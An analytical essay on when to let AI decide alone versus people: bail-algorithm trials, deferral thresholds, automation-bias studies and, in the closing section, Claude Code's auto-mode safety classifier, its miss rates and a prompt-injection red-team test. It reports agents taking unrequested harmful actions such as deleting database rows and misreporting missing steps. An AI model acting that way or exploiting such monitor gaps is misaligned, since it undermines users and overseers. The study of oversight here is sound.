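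Nobody can count the needless demands for bail in either half, because we never see how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore measure only the difference between the halves. Suppose each half has 1,000 people. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 560 who stay out of trouble and 190 who don't. With it, she releases 580 and 170. Since the halves are random, they contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. With the recommendation, 20 more of them went free, so about 20 fewer must have faced needless bail, although the totals remain unknown. Mistaken releases also fell by 20, so the judge made about 40 fewer errors.

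In the real trial, the judge agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but the share of wrong decisions did not clearly change.

The trial never let the algorithm decide alone, so the researchers could only put its performance within a range. An earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the counts for the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the recommendation:

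| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would demand bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 510 | 195 |
| Judge demanded bail | 89 | 149 |

Only the disagreements affect the comparison. The judge released the 195 people in the top right, so their outcomes are on record. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of them offended. The algorithm would have been right about those 60 and wrong about the other 135, which gives it 75 more errors than the judge. We don't know whether the 89 people in the bottom left would have offended without bail. If none would have, the algorithm was right about all 89 and makes 14 fewer errors than the judge overall. If all would have, it makes 164 more.

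The answer also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Say that a needless demand for bail is *r* times as bad as a mistaken release. On the assumption that most favours the algorithm, its extra loss compared with the judge is

135r − 60 − 89r = 46r − 60

which is above zero when *r* is more than about 1.3. From there on, the judge is the better choice whatever the 89 would have done. With the real outcomes for new crimes, and after allowing for chance, Ben-Michael and colleagues put that point at 1.78. Below it the data could not settle the matter, and they did not favour the algorithm at any value of *r* between 0.01 and 100.

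The algorithm's main fault was that it was too harsh. It would have required needless bail from many more people than the judge did, with no clear reduction in mistaken releases. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and found it too harsh as well. That is weak evidence about current AI, because the model is old and was given only the short list of facts that the Public Safety Assessment uses. All the results are provisional, since they cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial. Cash bail also doesn't always lead to jail, because some people pay it and go home.

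### Why the results differ

In the mid-Atlantic city most judges did worse than the algorithm, and in Dane County the algorithm did worse than the judge. Much of the conflict may come from the cut-offs. Take the invented 1,000 defendants again, and add a stricter rule that jails everyone with a score of 4 or 5:

| | Judge | Algorithm, same release rate | Algorithm, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
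| Released | 800 | 800 | 600 |
| Released and offended | 122 | 100 | 60 |
| Jailed needlessly | 162 | 140 | 300 |
| Total errors | 284 | 240 | 360 |

A good ranking of defendants can produce bad decisions if someone sets the cut-off in the wrong place. The scores are identical in the last two columns, yet the algorithm makes 44 fewer errors than the judge in one and 76 more in the other. Angelova and colleagues made the first kind of comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county actually used them, and these were stricter than the judge. In the 943 cases above, the algorithm recommended bail for 36% of people, while the judge demanded it from 25%.

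The choice of comparison also determines whether the weights matter. At a fixed release rate, each extra offender a judge releases means one more harmless person in jail, so whoever makes fewer of one error also makes fewer of the other. Under the strict rule, the algorithm releases 62 fewer offenders than the judge but jails 138 more harmless people, so it is better only for someone who thinks releasing an offender is more than 2.2 times as bad as jailing a harmless person.

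The algorithms were different too. The mid-Atlantic city built its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. Angelova and colleagues found that it predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model like the one in the 2018 study. Dane County's judge may also have been unusually good. If one judge in ten beats the algorithm in one city, the only judge in a trial elsewhere could easily be another who does.

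So Dane County's results are a good reason not to give that algorithm authority under its current rule, but they don't justify throwing away the scores. The county could first try a more lenient cut-off, though it might not gain much. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best policy on when to show the judge the recommendation. The policy they found shows it only for people with a warning flag for violence and fairly high scores on the other risks, and it cut the error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing it.

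### What an organisation can do

The easiest way to start is silent running, in which the AI decides every case and the organisation stores its answers, while staff carry on without seeing them. The answers need to stay hidden because Albright found that a recommendation can change judges' decisions even when it contains almost no new information for them.

Silent running also makes the audit much smaller if each case has a right answer that an auditor can find. When the AI and the staff agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the auditor can skip those cases when comparing the two. With separate samples, the refund company's auditor would have to check about 900 claims from each, or 1,800 in total, to tell the staff's error rate from the AI's. If both decide the same 900 claims and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 95, and the auditor needs to check only those.

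This assumes that the auditor can find the right answer without knowing who gave which answer. It also assumes that a different decision would not have changed the rest of the case, which is false when an AI agent's every action affects what it has to do next. Silent running does not solve the problem of selective labels either, because a lender would learn which of its borrowers the AI would have refused but nothing about the applicants whom only the AI would have accepted.

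To learn about those applicants, somebody has to lend to them. Suppose a lender rejects 5,000 people a year. It could approve 100 of them at random. If 20 default at a cost of $3,000 each, the experiment costs $60,000, less the interest from the 80 who repay. The lender now knows that the default rate among people it rejects is probably between 13% and 29%. It can also check which of them the AI would have accepted. If the AI would have accepted 30 and only 2 of those defaulted, the lender has probably been turning away good customers. A court cannot decently jail people at random, but it could randomly release some of the borderline defendants it would otherwise have jailed.

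More generally, an organisation can randomly assign cases to the AI, to staff, or to staff who see the AI's recommendation. This also picks up effects an audit would miss, such as delays and complaints. Where the law requires a human decision, the organisation can still randomise whether staff see the recommendation, as Dane County did.

Random assignment gives a fair comparison only if one case does not affect another. A judge who sees the algorithm's reasoning on Monday may apply it on Tuesday to people whose scores she cannot see, which would make the groups with and without visible scores look too similar. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests partly for this reason. An organisation can reduce the problem by randomising whole teams or weeks instead of single cases, though it will then need more cases.

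When a trial is illegal or would take too long, the organisation may still have years of records in which similar cases went to strict and lenient staff, and it can apply the methods from bail to those. These methods work only if cases reached staff more or less by chance, which the organisation can partly check by comparing the cases each person received. Angelova and colleagues did this and found that judges on the same shift had similar defendants. If an insurance company gives its best adjusters the hardest claims, comparing adjusters is worthless. Crash comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers have a similar problem when the two use different roads. The organisation also needs a fair number of decision-makers, some of them very lenient, because it can't fit a reliable trend line to five reviewers who all approve about 60% of applications.

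If none of this is possible, the organisation can still calculate bounds by assuming the best and then the worst about every hidden case. This requires little other knowledge, but the bounds are often too wide to help. When Angelova and colleagues tried the simplest version, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Each hidden case on which the AI and the staff disagree can shift the comparison by one error in either direction, so the width of the range is twice the share of such cases. In the Dane County example, 89 of 943 cases (9.4%) were hidden disagreements, so the range was 19 percentage points wide. If only 1% were hidden disagreements, the range would be 2 points wide and might well settle the question.

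The range can narrow a lot if we also assume, as seems reasonable, that the 89 people from whom the judge demanded bail were at least as risky as the 510 whom both the judge and the algorithm would release. Suppose 20% of the 510 went on to offend. Then at least 18 of the 89 would have offended, and the algorithm makes between 22 and 164 more errors than the judge, instead of between 14 fewer and 164 more. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the judge is better throughout this range. But this assumes the judge has some skill at spotting risky people, and in the mid-Atlantic city most judges' overrides were no better than chance.

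## At what point should the AI act alone instead of a person?

An organisation that knows how often its staff and its AI make mistakes could give every case to whichever is more accurate. Dividing the cases between them usually works better, because the AI's confidence varies from case to case. The AI acts alone when its confidence is above a threshold, and people decide the rest.

### The threshold

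Suppose a calibrated AI gives each answer a probability *p* of being right. If an error by the AI causes a loss of L_A, the expected loss from letting it act is (1 − p)L_A.

If a person decides instead, she is wrong with probability *h*, her error costs L_H, and review and delay cost *r*. The expected loss is then hL_H + r. The AI should act when (1 − p)L_A is smaller than this, or in other words when

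p > 1 − (hL_H + r)/L_A

Suppose people get 5% of cases wrong, a review costs $20, and any error costs $1,000. A human decision then costs an average of $70, with $50 from errors and $20 from review, so the AI can act alone if its probability of being right is at least 1 − 70/1,000 = 0.93. The AI's error rate can be as high as 7%, compared with the person's 5%, because skipping the review saves $20. If an AI error costs $5,000 and a human error still costs $1,000, the threshold rises to 0.986.

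A manager can have good reasons to enter a higher cost for AI errors, since software can repeat one mistake in thousands of cases. But a wrong diagnosis harms a patient equally whether a person or the AI makes it. If she enters $5,000 because she expects more blame for the AI's mistakes, she is adding her own loss to the patient's and will send too many cases to people.

Some decisions need two thresholds. If missing a disease costs $50,000, a false alarm costs $500, and a human decision costs $70 either way, the AI should be 99.86% sure before it clears a patient but only 86% sure before it refers one.

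At the refund company, a human decision costs $50 and an error costs $500, so the threshold is 0.90. This corresponds to the 10% error rate above which people became cheaper for all claims, but the company can now apply it to each claim separately. Suppose the AI is 98% sure on 9,000 claims and 78% sure on the other 1,000, which gives the same 400 errors as before. If the AI decides every claim, the errors cost $200,000. If staff decide the 1,000 doubtful claims, the AI's remaining 180 errors cost $90,000 and the staff cost $50,000, for a total of $140,000.

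That saving assumes that staff get 7% of the doubtful claims wrong, their average over all claims. If the AI is unsure because the paperwork is confusing, staff may struggle too. If they get more than 19% of these claims wrong, the AI should decide the claims itself despite its doubts. So *h* should be the staff's error rate on cases where the AI has that level of confidence, which the company has to measure separately.

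C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, published the classic version of this rule in 1970. His machine could "reject" a character by declining to name it. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *t*, the machine should reject whenever its confidence is below 1 − *t*. The formula above replaces *t* in Chow's rule with the cost of a human decision.

Learning to defer is a machine-learning method that Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag developed in 2020. The developer trains the system on past cases that include both the staff's decisions and the right answers, so that it learns which cases the staff handle better. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that such methods treat people's decisions as fixed, although people may decide differently once an AI is involved.

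### Giving a person the last word

Many organisations have a person make the final decision in every case, rather than setting a threshold above which the AI acts alone. They pay for every review, so this is better than letting the AI act alone only if the reviewer corrects enough mistakes to cover the cost. If a review costs $20 and an error costs $1,000, the reviewer has to cut the error rate by at least 2 percentage points.

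*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23.

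The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
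| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people's ability to tell when to trust the AI depends on how good they are at the task. People who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. If so, letting people overrule the AI helps least on the tasks they are bad at, which is also where the case for giving the AI authority is strongest.

The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the results, and found 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers. The pattern is much the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

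The AI agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The comparison is also a little unfair to the combination, because the better of the two scores it is compared with was picked after the fact and may be higher partly by luck. But with 50 people in each group, luck would account for at most about 0.08 of the 0.35.

Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments differed in too many ways to show that the division of labour was the cause. Giving people a chance to learn from their results may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to do so. Those that told people the right answers had tentatively better outcomes. Explanations from the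 AI were associated with gains when people also got this feedback and with losses when they did not. A company whose reviewers never learn how their cases turned out should therefore expect worse results.

### Following a failing AI

Reviewers miss mistakes partly because of automation bias, which means accepting an automated recommendation without enough checking. In a trial reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when an AI starts to fail. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none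 of the last ten.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They were less accurate than the AI when it worked well, and they still gave its answer 42% of the time when it was always wrong. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Half of the participants had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, which was meant to keep them thinking. But in the last block they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, so they must have switched from correct answers to the AI's wrong ones.

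Deferring to the AI was reasonable at the start. If a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the AI is right in about 86% of the disagreements. The physicians failed to notice when the AI was no longer 96% accurate, and they apparently never learned the right answers, which would have revealed the decline. Few real systems decline from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline would probably be even harder to notice. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong picture, so the drop there may have had two causes.

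Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

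Letting a person make the final decision is worthwhile only if people follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed throat disease with the help of an AI that analyses voices. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 39% of the time if it was right and 30% if it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

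When a very accurate AI greatly improves people's decisions, it can be easy to miss that the AI would have done better alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses. The AI's help corrected 9.1% of them and made 0.6% worse, raising the pathologists' accuracy from about 83% to 91%. But the AI's own prediction was wrong in only 2.3% of cases, so on these figures it would have made about a quarter as many errors alone as the pathologists made with its help.

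### Less effort and double-counting

Reviewers may also do less work because the AI is good. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a company that wants to find a good project. Its AI finds the best one with probability *E*. Its worker finds projects with probability *e*, and a higher *e* takes more effort. She picks the project she likes best, which gives the company only a share α of the best project's value.

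If the AI has the final say, the worker's search matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. The better the AI, the less reason she has to search. In a simple version of the model she chooses e = 1 − E, and the company receives

E + α(1 − E)²

as a share of the best project's value. The first term is the AI's success. The second covers cases where the AI fails and the worker succeeds. Suppose α is 0.8:

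| AI's chance of success | Worker's chance of success | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 |

An AI that succeeds less than 75% of the time leaves this company worse off than having no AI. Giving the worker the final say helps somewhat, because her search then always counts, but she still searches less if she is happy with what the AI would choose. Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may even prefer a less reliable AI, or one whose choices its workers dislike, so that they keep making an effort.

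The results in the table depend on how strongly the worker's effort responds to the AI's reliability. This worker searches perfectly without an AI and halves her effort when she has one that works half the time. If she enjoyed the work, or her pay depended on finding projects, the dip would be smaller or disappear.

Even a reviewer who works hard can combine information badly. In Amin and colleagues' model, the reviewer and the AI each see some of the clues in a case. A rational reviewer knows which clues they share and gives each clue its proper weight. She can always do at least as well as the AI by copying its answer, so automating the decision is better only if her time costs more than her contribution is worth. Amin and colleagues compare her with a reviewer who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, so he counts the shared clues twice.

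Suppose a case has many equally useful clues, and an estimate based on only one has an average squared error of 100. The reviewer has 10 of these clues, and the AI has 20, including 9 of hers.

| Who decides | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 10.0 |
| AI alone | 5.0 |
| Perfectly rational reviewer with AI | 4.8 |
| Double-counting reviewer with AI | 5.3 |

The rational reviewer counts each of the 21 clues once. The double-counting reviewer also has all 21, but she gives 9 of them twice the weight they deserve, and the resulting error outweighs the benefit of her one extra clue. A weak AI can even make her less accurate than she was alone. If the AI knows only 5 clues, 4 of which she already has, her error rises from 10.0 to 10.2 even though she gains a new clue.

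How long people remain useful depends on how much they know that the AI does not. A doctor who examines the patient has information that an AI reading the file lacks, while a second reader of the same X-ray may have almost none. Amin and colleagues find that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, automation eventually becomes the better choice, however much the information held by people and the AI overlaps. An organisation could delay that point by asking reviewers to report only facts the AI did not have, instead of giving a second opinion on the whole case.

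### An experiment in fact-checking

Models like these require the reviewer's habits as an input, and nobody can list them all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how often people are right at each level of AI confidence, whatever the reason.

The researchers recruited 1,501 people to represent US adults and asked each to judge 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material, which gave 45,030 judgements. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw an AI's probability that the statement was true, could search the internet, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at a $20 prize. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no internet access. Because its raw probabilities were unreliable, the researchers sorted them into 200 bins and replaced each probability with the share of true statements in its bin.

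Call the AI's probability *x*. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise, so it is right with probability *x* or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the share of people who classify a statement correctly when they see *x*. Some of the estimates were:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People shown it are right, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
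| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. The two did equally well when the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 0.33 or 0.69, so the AI should decide alone below 0.33 and above 0.69, and people should decide in between. This is the threshold formula with equal error costs and free reviews, except that *h* is now 1 − V(x), which changes with the AI's confidence.

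The researchers used V(x) to predict how accurate other arrangements would be, including some they had not yet tried. They then ran a second experiment in which new participants made 80,000 judgements across five of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its view | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| The same, but people do not see its view | 74.8% | 74.7% |
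| People decide everything and see the AI's view | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | not tested separately |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points. The largest error was for people without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people. This slightly violates the method's assumption that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability shown to her.

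Nearly all the benefit came from letting the AI judge the statements it was confident about and leaving the rest to people. Showing people the AI's view on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Dividing the work also cut the average human time per statement by about 55%, from 45 seconds to 20. An organisation that requires a person to make every decision should still show people the AI's view, and three rough signals (likely false, uncertain and likely true) would work about as well as exact probabilities.

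The gain over letting the AI decide everything was only about 1.6 percentage points, and the calculation left out the cost of people's time. In the first experiment, people spent an average of 47 seconds on a statement, which costs about 20 cents at $15 an hour. Where the AI is least sure, a person is right 12 percentage points more often than the AI. Human review is therefore worth paying for only if an error costs more than about $1.60. The actual threshold is somewhat higher, because people spent longer than average on uncertain statements. A website checking millions of trivial claims might reasonably use no human reviewers. A newspaper that could face a libel suit would use them for every uncertain claim.

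People did worse than the AI when it was confident because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that people gave about the right weight to the AI's view but too much to their own information, which is a different mistake from the double-counting in Amin's model. People also took about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when it was most unsure, much as Athey and colleagues would predict, but this did little harm to accuracy. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua that Agarwal and colleagues cite, people's effort fell so much that they did better with a less precise AI.

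The cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 apply to the 2024 version of GPT-4o, these statements and members of the public. A current model with internet access would be confident about many more statements, and those it was still unsure about would probably be hard for people too, so V(0.5) might fall from 62% towards 50%. It might be higher for professional fact-checkers. The method works for any yes-or-no decision whose right answer can be found. The organisation shows staff the AI's probability on a sample of cases, records how often staff are right at each level of probability, and lets the AI decide at the levels where it is right more often than they are.

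### Chains of actions

One mistake by an AI agent can cause others later in the same job. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a file in the wrong place and later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already read the file containing that step. If the agent plans its next action around the false report, that action may be wrong too.

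Yan and colleagues represent this with a model that seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Errors occur at some base rate, each error raises the rate for a while, and the effect then fades. If each error causes an average of *n* further errors directly, and *n* is below 1, one original error leads to

1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

errors in total. With *n* at 0.8, that is five. An error that costs $1,000 by itself then costs $5,000 with its consequences, which moves the threshold in the first example from 0.93 to 0.986. A company that prices each mistake separately would give such an agent too much authority.

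The best arrangement may also change during the job. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps normally, but in 10% of the ten steps after an error. Each mistake costs $500, and a person costs $20 a step, including her own errors. The agent normally costs $5 a step, so it should work alone. After an error it costs $50 a step, so a person should take over for ten steps, which saves $300. But she first has to find out what the agent has been doing, and if that takes more than $300 of her time, the agent should carry on.

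In simulations by Yan and colleagues, a policy that learned when to switch control between the agent and the person in charge did better overall than leaving either in control throughout. Constant human control produced the best work and the fewest surprises but cost the most, while constant autonomy had the opposite results. The learned policy fell between them on all three measures.

The evidence that real errors cluster is thinner. The researchers found that past errors helped to predict new ones in 78 coding sessions, which contained 52 errors, and in 9,017 decisions from another set of agent tests, but the labels for the coding errors were provisional. Errors could also cluster because some jobs are harder, in which case taking over after an error would still be sensible but would not stop a chain reaction. The simulations also assume that human checking weakens the spread of errors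 and that the supervisor sees each error as it happens, which the physicians listening to heart sounds mostly did not.

### What breaks the formula

The threshold works only if the AI's reported confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an AI reports 95% confidence but is right only 88% of the time. With the threshold at 0.93, it acts alone at an expected loss of $120 a case, compared with $70 for a person. The organisation can often correct this as Agarwal and colleagues did, by replacing each reported confidence figure with the share of past cases at that figure in which the AI was right. High thresholds take longer to check because they require more cases. At a threshold of 0.986, the AI can be wrong in at most 1.4% of cases, so by the 3/*n* rule the organisation needs about 214 cases at that level of confidence without an error.

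Some systems are too inaccurate for their confidence to be much help in deciding when they should act alone. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) studied software that helps a robot recognise what a person is doing. The software's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones until its accuracy reached a threshold, which ranged from 33% to 70% across three sets of recordings. On one set, the error rate was 36.5% across all predictions and 19.9% among the most confident tenth. That is still too high for a robot moving heavy objects near people.

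Gaus and colleagues also compared seven ways of measuring the software's confidence and found that they led to nearly the same decisions. The choice of threshold mattered far more, and it depends on how bad an error is compared with handing over, which somebody has to specify. When errors were minor compared with handing over, the robot did best to act on every prediction. When an error was counted as 20 times as bad as handing over, it did best to hand over often.

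Those costs are usually guesses, but a wrong guess does limited damage near the threshold, where the AI and the person cost about the same. If the AI is 95% sure and the company estimates the cost of an error at $1,000 when it is really $5,000, the AI acts and costs the company $250 on average, when a person would have cost $70. If the company estimates $5,000 when the real cost is $1,000, it pays $70 for a person when the AI would have cost $50 on average. In this example, guessing too low wastes $180 per case and guessing too high wastes $20, though a company with many such cases could still lose a lot by guessing too high. The company can calculate the threshold for its lowest and highest plausible costs and count the cases that fall in between. If there are few, a better estimate is not worth paying for.

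Changing conditions are harder to handle because the old records don't describe the new cases. Gaus and colleagues found that confidence still picked out likely errors when they removed half the frames from the recordings. But when they showed the software a kind of activity it had never learned, its confidence was almost no help in identifying errors. A refund AI might be just as confident when a new type of fraud appears, and no confidence threshold would send those claims to a person.

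The staff's error rate can also rise as they lose practice. If the company keeps using the old value of *h*, the staff will get cases that the AI should handle.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice a failing system, because they can track its results across many patients. The refund company could track its AI's results by auditing a random tenth of the 9,000 claims the AI decides alone each year. At $30 per careful audit, this would cost $27,000 a year, less than half of the $60,000 the company saves by dividing the claims. The auditor would check 75 claims a month and expect to find one or two errors. If the AI's error rate on these claims rose from 2% to 10%, she would find seven or eight, and the company could send the claims back to staff while it looked for the cause.

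## What do the two costs look like for coding agents?

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software by editing files and running commands. Most commands, such as running a test, are harmless, but a few can delete a database or publish a company's private code. A company's three main options are to have a person approve each command, let an automated check approve or block it, or remove the checks.

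Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an automated check called auto mode, and in August made it the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan. OpenAI released a similar check for its agent, Codex, in April. Developers who keep these settings let an AI decide whether to run commands that they used to approve one at a time.

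### How the check works

In auto mode, commands that only read files run without review. A second AI model reviews riskier ones. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command. The second model first makes a quick judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags a command, it reviews it again at more length. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over the approvals.

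Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates as of March:

| | Harmless commands blocked | Dangerous commands missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 commands in Anthropic employees' sessions. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do something dangerous that the employee did not want, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote at the time that the check was a big improvement for people who had switched off approvals, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every command carefully.

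### How many people review carefully?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts they see. That figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of commands.

A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They stopped the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

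The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may come from differences between the people who had short and long sessions, but the drop fits what we know about automation bias. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person for approval more often can make an agent less safe, because someone who has already approved 300 harmless commands is likely to approve the next one without reading it.

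The testers also added very little to auto mode's check. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116.

### How much the evidence can bear

Anthropic sells the product and earns more when its agents run for longer. The testers also weren't working on their own code. A developer whose database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt, so 13.6% may be too low for real work.

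People can do better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. They had good reason to stay alert, because they had only 18 prompts to read, in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. A developer using a coding agent may see hundreds of prompts, nearly all for harmless commands, written in code.

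Writing rules in advance did not help. A second group could tell the assistant to allow, refuse or ask about each type of action, but they blocked only about 40% of the seven unrequested actions. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about.

Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

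The two groups of users may have been doing different work, since nobody assigned them to a mode at random. The comparison also depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Then 10,000 manual sessions would include 6.3 with serious harm, and 10,000 auto mode sessions would include 7.2. Auto mode would be slightly worse, even though the published percentages would not change. Anthropic could resolve this uncertainty about flagging by publishing the rates for all sessions.

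The claim about output has a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review. But the most enthusiastic users probably adopted it first, and they may already have been shipping more. Pull requests also range from corrected typos to large features, so counting them is a rough way to measure output.

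Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could make the agent do something harmful. None of 720 attempts succeeded against auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4%. But they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and if the repetitions add little information, the limit is closer to 4%. A determined attacker would also look for scenarios that weren't tested.

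In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that people stop reading prompts and that auto mode is better than constant approvals. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions. His view seems right, since the experiment is good evidence that routine approval of commands catches little, but the other figures are much weaker.

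### An account per 10,000 commands

We can use the experiment's catch rates in the same kind of calculation as we did for the refund claims. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands that would each need approval, and one of them would do $5,000 of damage. Each prompt takes a developer 7.5 seconds, which costs $0.125 at $60 an hour. (Yan's participants took about 8 seconds per prompt.) The automated check wrongly blocks 0.4% of the commands, or 40, and each wrong block costs $2 in lost time. We ignore the cost of running the check, which Anthropic no longer charges subscribers for.

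| | Manual approval | No check | Automated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | $1,250 | $0 | $0 |
| Wrong blocks | $0 | $0 | $80 |
| Expected damage | $4,320 | $5,000 | $550 |
| Expected loss | $5,570 | $5,000 | $630 |

Manual approval costs more than having no check at all. It prevents 13.6% of the damage, so it costs less than no check only if the dangerous command would do more than about $9,200 of damage ($1,250/0.136). At the 5% catch rate late in a session, that threshold rises to $25,000. If ten commands in 10,000 were dangerous instead of one, the $9,200 threshold would fall to about $920 per dangerous command.

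The automated check is the cheapest option by a wide margin, even under more pessimistic assumptions. At the 17% miss rate from March, it costs $930. If developers caught 59.6% of dangerous commands, as Yan's participants did with unrequested actions, manual approval would cost $3,270. That is less than having no check but still about five times the cost of the automated one.

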